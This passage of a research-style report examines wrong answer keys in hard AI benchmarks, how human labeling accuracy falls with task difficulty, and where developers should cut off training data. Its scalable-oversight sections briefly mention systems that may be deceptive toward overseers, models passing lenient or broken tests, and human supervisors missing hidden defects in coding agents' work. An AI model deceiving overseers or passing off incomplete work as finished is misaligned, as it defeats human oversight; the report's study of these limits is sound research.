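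That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

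If the true error rate was about the same in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI added problems after the second reviewers' check, including all of Tier 4, the hardest group. But the gap is large enough to suggest that human re-checking misses most errors in problems like these. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", and a reviewer who follows the author's argument could easily overlook one.

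The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly stated questions. All the models scored higher on the corrected version, which suggests that correct answers had often been marked wrong under the old answer key. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 as about 35% before the corrections and 72.5% after.

The corrections alone can't quite explain the whole increase. The first score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. If GPT-5.5 had solved none of the seven removed problems, and its answers to all twelve corrected ones had been right but marked wrong, its corrected score would be 29 out of 41, or 71%. That is the most favourable case, so chance or different test settings probably contributed a good deal.

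### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, written by specialists around the world. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that they tested each question on leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final decision. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

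FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam, using one of its own agents and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

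An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't always wrong, since the paper may be mistaken or describe slightly different conditions. The benchmark's maintainers replied with their own expert review of a health-focused subset, and the reviewers disagreed with 18% of the official answers. The figure rose to 25%, not far from FutureHouse's result, when a single expert's dissent was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. Even 18% is high for questions that had passed two rounds of review.

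*HLE-Verified* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for a subset of questions already identified as problematic. Its reviewers judged the question, answer and written explanation separately, marking each as valid, invalid or uncertain. Most of the questions were valid, but only about half of the answers were, and more explanations were invalid than valid. Training a model on the explanations could therefore teach it faulty reasoning even where the final answer is right. These proportions don't apply to the whole benchmark.

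### Software tests as the answer key

Programmers can fix a bug in many ways, so software benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the issue, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one.

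OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
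|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't specify | 49 | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check for extra features | 26 | The description covers one bug, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time |
| Other | 7 | |

Those 82 tasks are 16% of all 500. This is a minimum, because the engineers didn't review the other 362. It is already above the 5% to 10% Epoch AI estimated for the same benchmark, though Epoch AI notes that its figure depends on how strictly reviewers judge a task.

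Tests that demand details the task doesn't mention should make a model fail, so most tasks with that fault are probably among the 138. Some may have been missed because models had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Choosing tasks that models failed would also miss tests that are too lenient, because an incomplete solution can pass them.

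OpenAI looked for lenient tests in its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27%) to be broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 (34%) to be broken. They named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

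Models can still pass a broken task. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound. Models must therefore have passed at least 105 of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original solution.

### Why wrong labels collect among the items models fail

Auditors often start with the items that models fail, and some benchmark developers keep only those items. Both practices raise the share of wrong labels among the selected items, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. The same problem affects the model-based rankings of school questions.

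Suppose 3% of the labels in a benchmark of 1,000 items are wrong, and a model fails 95% of the mislabeled items and 10% of the correctly labeled ones. It then fails 28.5 of the 30 mislabeled items and 97 of the other 970. The share of mislabeled items among all those it fails is

(0.03 × 0.95) / (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.10) = 0.0285 / 0.1255 ≈ 23%

The share depends heavily on how good the model is. In the table, the labels stay the same and only the model's failure rate on correctly labeled items changes.

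| Failure rate on correctly labeled items | Items failed, out of 1,000 | Wrong labels among failed items | Wrong labels among solved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 514 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 126 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 48 | 59% | 0.2% |

This pattern can appear even if people label hard tasks as accurately as easy ones. If they were right on 97% of tasks at every level of difficulty, sorting tasks by whether the model in the middle row failed them would still give a "hard" set with 77% accurate labels and an "easy" set with 99.8%. Comparing the two sets would wrongly suggest that human accuracy falls sharply on hard tasks.

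The easy set is this clean only if the model rarely repeats the labelers' mistakes. If a common misconception caused the wrong labels and the model failed only 30% of those items, 2.3% of the labels in the easy set would still be wrong, compared with 3% before sorting.

Images provide the best data on this effect because people have relabeled all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by the object they show. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used those new labels to find which images were originally mislabeled, then sorted the images by how many image classifiers got them wrong.

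| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one standard classifier gets wrong | About 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

Guo relates these quantities with a formula:

share wrong after filtering = share wrong before × share of wrong labels kept / share of all images kept

The strictest filter keeps about 21% of the mislabeled images, compared with under 2% of the correctly labeled ones. Only 11% of the images it keeps are suitable for a hard test, meaning that the label is correct, only one object is labeled, and no classifier named anything actually in the picture.

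ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark built in a similar way. It contains 10,980 images that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misclassified in all 324 zoomed and cropped versions. About half come from ImageNet, so Guo could use the existing relabeling for them. Annotators had found none of the accepted objects in 32% of these images.

For the other half, one volunteer labeled a sample of 200 images without seeing any model's output. The volunteer could decide on 143 of them and judged 41% of those images' official labels wrong. Weighting the two halves by size gives an estimated error rate of 36% for the whole benchmark. The volunteer had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on images with known answers, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 44%, with a range of 36% to 59%. Some photographs in this half show objects that are hard to recognise, so a few of the labels judged wrong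 may be right.

Keeping only the items that a model gets wrong doesn't always leave a benchmark with more wrong labels. ImageNet-A was built from images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. The classifier also had to choose among only 200 types of object instead of 1,000, which made the filter less likely to collect wrong labels. Guo's volunteer found wrong labels in 10% of the images they could decide on, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. This result is uncertain because the volunteer couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images in the sample.

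Humanity's Last Exam only admitted questions that models failed. If 10% of the submitted questions had wrong official answers, and models failed all of those but only half of the others, 18% of the admitted questions would have wrong official answers. This matches the maintainers' figure, but the inputs are invented and later reviewers presumably removed some errors. Besiroglu and colleagues describe no such requirement for FrontierMath, so its 42% figure is stronger evidence that experts make many mistakes on very hard problems.

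Failed items are still a good place to look for errors. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, came from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. Checking only such questions finds many errors per hour of work, but it leaves the overall error rate unknown. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts also checked ImageNet images that an automatic error detector had not flagged. About 16% of those were mislabeled, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%.

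### Wrong answers, ambiguous questions and faulty tests

Only some of the faults that these audits found are evidence about how well people label hard tasks. The most direct evidence is a wrong answer to a clear question, because an expert tried to get it right and failed. Many of the contradicted answers in Humanity's Last Exam seem to be like this.

An ambiguous question can be easy. Annotators in language inference disagreed about everyday sentences, and the 20% of chemistry and biology answers that depended on interpretation may also belong to easy questions. Changing the official answer wouldn't fix an ambiguous question, since the new answer would be just as open to dispute.

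People may have solved a task correctly even if its test is faulty. The programmers who fixed the original bugs in SWE-bench wrote solutions that worked, and many of their tests were meant to check only those particular changes. High rates of faulty tests are therefore weak evidence of whether engineers can solve hard programming tasks. They do matter if a developer uses the tests as labels, because tests that are too strict reject correct solutions, and tests that are too lenient accept incomplete ones, which can train a model to produce incomplete work.

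In MMLongBench-Doc-V2, a capable system disagrees with the official answer on about 95 questions where the reviewers couldn't prove that answer wrong, so they left it unchanged. All of these questions require counting or listing things across a document, and questions of that kind are the hardest in the benchmark. If auditors generally correct only what they can prove, they will miss more errors as questions get harder to check.

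### Why the rates don't form a curve

It is tempting to plot these rates against difficulty and read off how quickly expert labels deteriorate. The audits differ too much for that.

| Benchmark | Items examined | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The original 350 problems | An error that led to correction or removal | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (FutureHouse) | 321 chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicts the answer | About 30% |
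| Humanity's Last Exam (maintainers) | A health-focused subset | Experts disagree with the answer | 18% or 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Serious fault in the tests or description | 59%, or at least 16% of all tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 flagged tasks | Tests or description are broken | 27% or 34% of all tasks |
| ImageNet-Hard | Matched ImageNet images and a sample of the rest | No accepted label fits the image | 36%, or 44% after correction |

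A measured error rate can depend as much on the definition of an error as on the labels themselves. For the same original labels on ImageNet's validation images, earlier estimates of the share that were wrong were 6% and nearly 20%, while the two human relabelings that Guo used put it at 11.1% and 15.7%.

The benchmarks also have no common scale of difficulty. FrontierMath problems are hard because specialists need hours or days to solve them. ImageNet-Hard images are hard for CLIP, but a person might recognise many of them at a glance, so the benchmark's 36% error rate doesn't belong at the hard end of a scale of difficulty for people.

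Even a well-measured error rate for a benchmark's answer key isn't the same as a labeler's error rate. Question writers can choose topics they know well, and may start from an answer and build the question around it, while a labeler has to answer whatever question comes next. A benchmark whose answer key is 80% correct could therefore contain many questions that most experts in the field would get wrong.

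Comparing groups of problems within a single audit avoids some of these difficulties. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%). The lower tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, yet the error rate was no higher in Tier 4. Because Tier 4 has only 50 problems, its rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. Separate figures for Tiers 1, 2 and 3 would test this better, because errors could be rare in the undergraduate problems and common in the other two tiers.

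## Does human accuracy drop at a boundary or decline smoothly?

If people are right about nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and then start to fail, a developer only has to find that level to know where to stop trusting labels. There is no natural cutoff if accuracy slips a little with each increase in difficulty. We can't tell from the benchmark audits which is true, because they don't share a scale of difficulty. Even with a common scale, accuracy could appear to drop sharply or decline smoothly depending on how difficulty is measured.

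### Circular measures and stretched scales

Solve rate cannot show whether accuracy drops at a boundary or declines smoothly. If a researcher defines difficulty as the share of people who fail a task, accuracy always falls in a straight line from 100% to 0% as difficulty rises. A Rasch difficulty estimated from the same answers has the same problem, except that the line becomes the formula's S-shaped curve. Zhou and colleagues' scores have a milder version of the problem, because expected failure rises with the score by construction, though actual failure need not. A fair test requires a proxy not derived from people's success or failure, such as the number of steps in a solution.

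Whether accuracy seems to drop at a boundary or decline smoothly also depends on the scale of the difficulty proxy. Suppose accuracy halves with every additional hour that a task takes. On a plot marked at 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, accuracy is 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%, a decline that gradually levels off. Plotting the same curve with evenly spaced marks at 1 minute, 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours gives 99%, 95%, 84%, 50% and 6%, which looks like a plateau followed by a steep drop.

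Stretching or squeezing the difficulty scale can't remove a true jump, where accuracy differs greatly between tasks of almost identical difficulty. It also can't change the order of the tasks. A developer can therefore measure the share of the task pool that lies between the point where accuracy drops below 95% and the point where people are only guessing. This share depends on the pool, but it is the same whether difficulty is measured in minutes or logarithms of minutes. If the share is 3%, there is a boundary for practical purposes, even if the curve has no jump.

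### Errors that accumulate over steps

The simplest argument for a smooth decline is that long tasks offer more chances to slip. If every step has to be right and errors are independent,

accuracy = (reliability per step) ^ (number of steps)

The table shows this for labelers who get each step right 98% of the time, and for a mixed group with the same average reliability.

| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
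|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 98% per step | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| Half at 99.5%, half at 96.5% | 91% | 83% | 70% | 47% | 32% | 18% |

Mixing the two halves flattens the curve because, at 100 steps, the weaker half almost never succeeds while the stronger half is still right about 60% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute fits the AI agents' results about as well as METR's own curve and uses one parameter instead of two. Under this rule, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

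People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. Their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Squaring the success rate each time task length doubles gives 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's essay gives 12.5% at 6 hours and 6.25% at 12 hours, which halves the rate at each doubling instead of squaring it, so the gap between people's results and the rule is much wider than he suggests. He offers two explanations: people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the curve may combine results from people of different ability, as in the second row of the table.

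Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a later fit by Hamilton that allows the failure rate to change with task length:

P(success) = exp(−(length / s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale of the curve, and κ = 1 gives a constant failure rate. Hamilton's value of κ for people is about 0.37. If success is 50% at 1.5 hours, the curve gives 22% at 12 hours, close to what METR observed, and 90% at about half a minute. So accuracy declines gradually, from 90% to 22% as tasks get more than a thousand times longer. But METR's shortest tasks are single decisions and its longest are engineering projects, so the curve doesn't show how accuracy changes as one kind of task gets longer.

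### What a smooth average can hide

Suppose people's average success rate on two-hour tasks is 50%. Each task might have a 50% success rate, or everyone might solve half of the tasks and nobody the other half. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare pairs of attempts at the same task. Both attempts succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second.

Zhao proves a general version of this for AI agents. Even a precisely measured curve of success against task length, if it has one of the usual shapes, can't rule out a failure rate that rises as the agent works through a task. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task, because the agent has two hours in which to fail either way.

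In METR's original data, five leading models succeeded twice on the same task more often than a constant failure rate allows. In the enlarged collection, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of inherent difficulty. Zhao adds that the failure rate may really rise within a task, or human time may be an imprecise measure of a task's difficulty.

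METR's smooth curve for people could also come from a mix of tasks that nearly everyone gets right and tasks that nearly everyone gets wrong, with the second kind more common among longer tasks. If so, extra labelers would do little to improve accuracy on the long tasks.

### Shlegeris's argument about cost

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues for a gradual decline, based on how much human attention oversight takes. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge the actions of AI systems, even very capable ones. Shlegeris thinks the central case is a system that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand, but only after a prohibitive amount of time. He considers this more central than the case people usually picture, in which humans are unable to understand the actions. Researchers in his scenario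 can still produce a few labels, but each one is hard and expensive.

The budget for each action then determines how subtle a problem reviewers can catch. Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, since reviewing one would cost more than the whole project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people, and he finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a review that used the project's entire budget.

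In replies to the post, some commenters question what it means to understand an action. One points out that a maze-solving program's left turn makes sense only as part of its whole route. A reply gives the example of a system that fixes a bug and submits the new code for review. The reviewer needs to understand parts of the code base, the tests and the purpose of the change. The exchange leads to the conclusion that reviewers need to know only how good the proposed solution is, not what the best one would be. Another commenter agrees with the quantitative view but links to work on obfuscated arguments (long arguments with a flaw that is very hard to locate) as a case where other kinds of difficulty return.

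Shlegeris also suggests that larger models might learn from fewer labels, which would let developers spend much more on each label. A reply cites a paper that found that larger reinforcement learning models were more sample-efficient, although that paper used a multi-agent set-up.

The post makes a good case that human accuracy depends on the time available, but it offers no measurements, and Shlegeris asks for research on this relationship. His view is also compatible with a sharp boundary. With ten minutes per action, reviewers might catch nearly every problem up to a certain subtlety and almost none beyond it. More time would move that boundary but might not make the decline more gradual.

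### What could cause a boundary

Missing knowledge produces an abrupt change for an individual. Someone who knows a fact answers a four-option question about it correctly almost every time, and someone who doesn't is right 25% of the time. For a group, accuracy is

25% + 75% × (share of the group who know the fact)

The share of a group that knows a fact can take any value, so the group's accuracy can decline smoothly as facts become more obscure, even though each member either knows the answer or guesses.

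A time limit shorter than the task also seems to guarantee a sharp drop. But people work at different speeds, and this blurs the drop considerably. With the same spread of working times as in the earlier example of an eight-hour limit, the limit has this effect on tasks of different lengths:

| Median time needed | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who finish in time | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% |

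Trick questions can push accuracy below chance, because many people choose the same wrong answer. But they can occur at any difficulty, so they create a boundary only if they become much more common above some difficulty.

The best experimental evidence for a boundary comes from *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005). Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. In a three-way interaction, for example, a fertiliser might help only when a plant gets plenty of water, and this might be true in sandy soil but not in clay. Such problems are hard to split into smaller steps because the variables have to be considered together.

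"How Many Variables Can Humans Process?" found that accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and that people did no better than chance on five-way ones. It concluded that people can process about four variables at most. This drop is much steeper than METR's curve, and the measure of difficulty, the number of variables, doesn't depend on people's answers. But variables come in whole numbers, so the results can't distinguish a sudden jump from a steep, smooth decline. The choice of scale is also open to dispute. If each variable has two values, going from three variables to five raises the number of combinations from 8 to 32, so the same drop is spread over a fourfold increase.

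People in that study noticed their difficulty, and their confidence dropped along with their performance (University of Queensland, 2005). In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI coding agents, and their confidence stayed flat across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. People can tell when they don't understand a graph, but a program that passes an inadequate test looks finished. Developers therefore can't rely on labelers to report when a task has become too hard for them.

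### Claims that human evaluation fails

Writers on AI oversight often say that human evaluation will fail beyond some point, but they usually define that point by the AI system's capability, not the task's difficulty. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. *What is scalable oversight?*, an online explainer, says more definitely that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, because such a system may have key information people lack and may be deceptive. *Oversight Assistants* argues that oversight driven mainly by people doesn't scale as AI systems advance.

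None of these claims gives a level of capability at which evaluation fails, and "much smarter" is compatible with a long decline. The explainer's two reasons still matter because, unlike extra steps alone, both could make wrong answers look right to most labelers at once.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form, using AI systems in place of human overseers. It models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, each with an Elo rating for that game. As a player's general capability increases, its rating stays flat while it is incompetent at the game, rises linearly, and flattens again once it has mastered the game. The chance of successful oversight depends on the difference between the two ratings. When the stronger system led by 400 Elo points in general capability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but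 only 10.0% of the time in a game about finding backdoors in code. Oversight therefore has no single level at which it stops working, and where and how steeply its success rate declines depends on the task.

### Majority voting makes the drop steeper

Developers often collect several labels per task and keep the majority answer, which changes the shape of the curve. The table shows how often a majority of 11 people is right on yes/no questions.

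| Accuracy of one labeler | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, independent errors | over 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| Majority, shared errors | 94% | 83% | 72% | 61% | 50% | 39% | 28% |

If voters' errors are independent, a fall in individual accuracy from 80% to 40% lowers the accuracy of the majority vote from 99% to 25%. When individual accuracy is near 50%, each one-point change in it changes the vote's accuracy by about 2.7 points. With 101 voters, individual accuracy of 60% would give a vote accuracy of about 98%, and 40% would give about 2%. A steep drop in the accuracy of voted labels is therefore not evidence that individual accuracy drops steeply.

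The last row shows a case where people share errors, with 95% of them getting some questions right and 95% getting the others wrong. If individual accuracy is 60%, about 61% of the questions are ones most people get right, and the vote is correct on almost exactly those. With shared errors, voting doesn't make the average curve much steeper, but it also doesn't help much on the easier tasks. At 80% individual accuracy, about 17% of the voted labels are wrong, compared with about 1% when errors are independent.

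Labelers who use the same AI system are likely to share errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of assistance showed people a model's top two answers. On the 122 items where confidence was low, it raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Seeing the model's output directly led people to adopt its wrong answers more than half the time, so the votes of 11 labelers who consult that model are far from independent.

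*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a small study, reports an extreme failure of majority voting. Ten volunteers read transcripts and judged whether an AI system had followed its instructions fully, partially or only in appearance. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. A shared bias against judging responses compliant could explain this, but so could guessing. If a majority means at least six votes, ten people guessing among three answers would reach a correct majority only about 8% of the time, and they would miss all 15 about 30% of the time.

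### Four problems with 20 responses each

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, gave the same four problems to students and staff at a German university in three survey waves over six months. Their dataset is too small to reveal much about the shape of the decline in accuracy.

| | 20% of 150 | Right angle in a triangle | Probability over two draws | Highest profit under constraints |
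|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wave 1 | 100% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| Correct, wave 2 | 90% | 95% | 55% | 47% |
| Correct, wave 3 | 95% | 81% | 67% | 48% |
| Called the problem simple, wave 1 | 100% | 55% | 15% | 32% |

Wave 1 looks like a steady decline. It had 20 responses per problem, so the standard error for the third problem is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 11 percentage points

The standard error is also about 11 points for the fourth problem and 8 for the second. Suppose people were really right 92.5% of the time on both of the easier problems and 57.5% of the time on both of the harder ones. Each observed figure would be only 7.5 points from the true one, and there would be about a one-in-five chance that all 20 people solved the first problem. These results therefore don't rule out a step, and the wave 2 results look like one.

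More responses would shrink the standard errors, but they wouldn't fix the horizontal axis, which numbers the problems 1 to 4 with no evidence that they are equally far apart in difficulty. Their order is also doubtful, because 32% of participants in wave 1 called the profit problem simple, compared with 15% for the probability problem. If the problems were ordered by these ratings, accuracy would go from 100% to 85% to 50% and back up to 65%.

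The figures also don't measure unaided accuracy, since 72% of those who answered the question about ChatGPT in wave 1 said they had asked it about the probability problem. People could skip problems, too. In wave 2, 31 people answered the first problem and only 15 answered the last, so accuracy on the last one may exclude many who would have got it wrong. The paper gives conflicting figures for the profit problem in wave 3, 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another. Hümmer and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it shows only that people did worse on the last two problems than on the first two.

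### An experiment that could decide the question

A better experiment would use tasks whose difficulty a researcher can raise in small increments without changing anything else. A program could generate calculations or logic puzzles that need from 1 to 30 steps and compute the correct answers, which would keep human error out of the reference. With 20 problems of each length and 20 people per problem, each length would have 400 responses. The standard error for each length would be at most about 2.5 percentage points if the responses were independent, and somewhat more because responses to the same problem are related. All 30 lengths would require 12,000 responses, or 100 each from 120 people.

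Everyone would work alone, without an AI system, and say when they were giving up instead of guessing. The researcher would randomly give some people four times as long as others. A parallel set of puzzles would keep the number of steps fixed and vary how many variables a person has to consider at once. The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause of errors | One person's accuracy as tasks get harder | Effect of four times as much time |
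|---|---|---|
| Slips at each step | Falls by a constant proportion with each added step | Small, unless people use the time to check their work |
| Too many variables at once | Stays high, then falls to guessing within one or two variables | Small, unless writing things down helps |
| Too little time | Stays high, then falls near the limit | The drop moves to tasks about four times as long |
| Shared misconceptions | Depends on which puzzles contain a trap | Small |

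The researcher would need to examine each person's results separately, because averaging 120 people's sharp drops at different points would produce a smooth curve. Comparing how often two people are both right about the same puzzle would show whether people make errors on the same puzzles. Zhao's method uses repeated runs by the same agent, but people remember puzzles they have seen, so each person would need several different puzzles of the same length.

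Generated puzzles can't show how missing knowledge affects accuracy, and they may trigger few of the misconceptions that affect real labels, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison on real tasks whose answers come from a measurement or a proof. The researcher would also have to fix the difficulty ratings before anyone attempts the tasks.

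## Choosing a cutoff: label quality against training coverage

Even if human accuracy declines smoothly as tasks get harder, a developer who trains on easy tasks has to choose a cutoff. A lower cutoff gives cleaner labels but moves the training data further from the hard tasks the developer cares about. To choose well, the developer needs to know how much performance a model loses when its training tasks are too easy, and how much it loses from wrong labels.

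Researchers have generally not based their cutoffs on measured label accuracy. Hase and colleagues used percentiles for three of their measures, counting questions below the 30th as easy and those above the 70th as hard, and set the other cutoffs by hand, such as grade 5 for science questions. A percentile cutoff selects the same share of a dataset whether people get 99% or 60% of the selected questions right. In the MATH experiment, Sun and colleagues split the problems after level 3, which they note keeps the two sides balanced. The sizes of the five levels are roughly in the ratio 1:2:2:3:3, so levels 1 to 3 hold about 45% of the problems. These choices are reasonable for comparing training sets, but they don't show that people label the easy side correctly.

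### How much easy training data recovers

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, easy data recovers 80% of the gain from hard data.

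With eight or ten examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% on all six human measures of difficulty. Training a small classifier on the model's internal activations or fine-tuning the model on 160 examples gave similar results, although fine-tuning on easy word problems from GSM8K worked less well.

Ten school questions can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text. If so, the human labels don't need to cover hard tasks, because pretraining already has. This would apply less to a skill the model lacks. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

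The model recovered less of the gain when the gap in difficulty was wider. On college-level science and mathematics questions, it recovered 74% of the gain after seeing 8th-grade science questions and 57% after seeing 3rd-grade ones. The school questions come from a different dataset, which may explain some of the shortfall from 100%, but the drop from 74% to 57% probably reflects difficulty.

Hase and colleagues also looked for conditions in which easy data is the better choice. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so they compared 40 easy examples with 20 hard ones. More often than not, the easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions. In another test, they simulated label errors at twice the rate in hard data as in easy data. Easy data gave better results once the error rates reached 10% in easy data and 20% in hard data.

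Their evidence for the two-to-one cost is weak. They cite the dataset's 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college questions, but its makers may have had other reasons for including fewer college ones. The assumption about errors has better support. Experts are estimated to get about 90% of MMLU questions right and at most 72% of difficult graduate-level science questions, which would make the error rate on the hard questions almost three times as high.

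### Training a judge on easy problems

Sun and colleagues found that how much a low cutoff hurts performance depends on what the labels are for. When they fine-tuned models to write solutions, leaving out levels 4 and 5 lowered accuracy on 500 test problems by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. They also trained reward models on the easy levels to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, then used the reward models' scores to weight a vote among many generated solutions to each test problem. The weighted vote beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems.

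The result was similar in programming. A reward model trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 candidate programs for each interview-level problem. Its choice was correct on 32 of 300 problems, compared with 10 when there was only one candidate. Choosing at random among the 16 would also have given about 10, so the reward model must have had some ability to pick out correct programs for problems harder than those in its training data.

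The evidence is weaker for using such a reward model to train the model that writes the solutions. The best version solved 34.0% of the 500 problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on every level. Most of its improvement came on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which means three more solved out of the roughly 262 that the published percentages imply. With a different training algorithm, adding hard questions without answers lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

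A judge may generalize better because a mistake in algebra looks much the same in a short solution as in a long one. If that is the reason, a developer who uses labels to train a judge can use a lower cutoff than one who uses them to train a model to write answers.

### Results that favour harder training data

Kordi and colleagues found much less transfer between difficulty levels. They divided each of their six benchmarks into tenths by how hard the questions were for models, fine-tuned a model on one tenth, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every tenth with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training helped mainly on tenths of similar difficulty. A model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro did well on neighbouring tenths, but its performance fell quickly on the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was wide enough, some models did worse than before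 training. Models trained on the hardest BBH questions also got worse at easy ones.

An easy set used in practice would be broader than this. With a cutoff at the 60th percentile, it would contain the six easiest tenths of the tasks, and the hardest of those tenths would be close in difficulty to the excluded tasks. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test mixtures, but their results suggest that such a set would help more with tasks just above the cutoff than with those far above it.

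Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached a more extreme conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. Before training the model, they had it attempt each GSM8K problem five times and ranked the problems by its success rate. They then trained it on only a tenth of the problems. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
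| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

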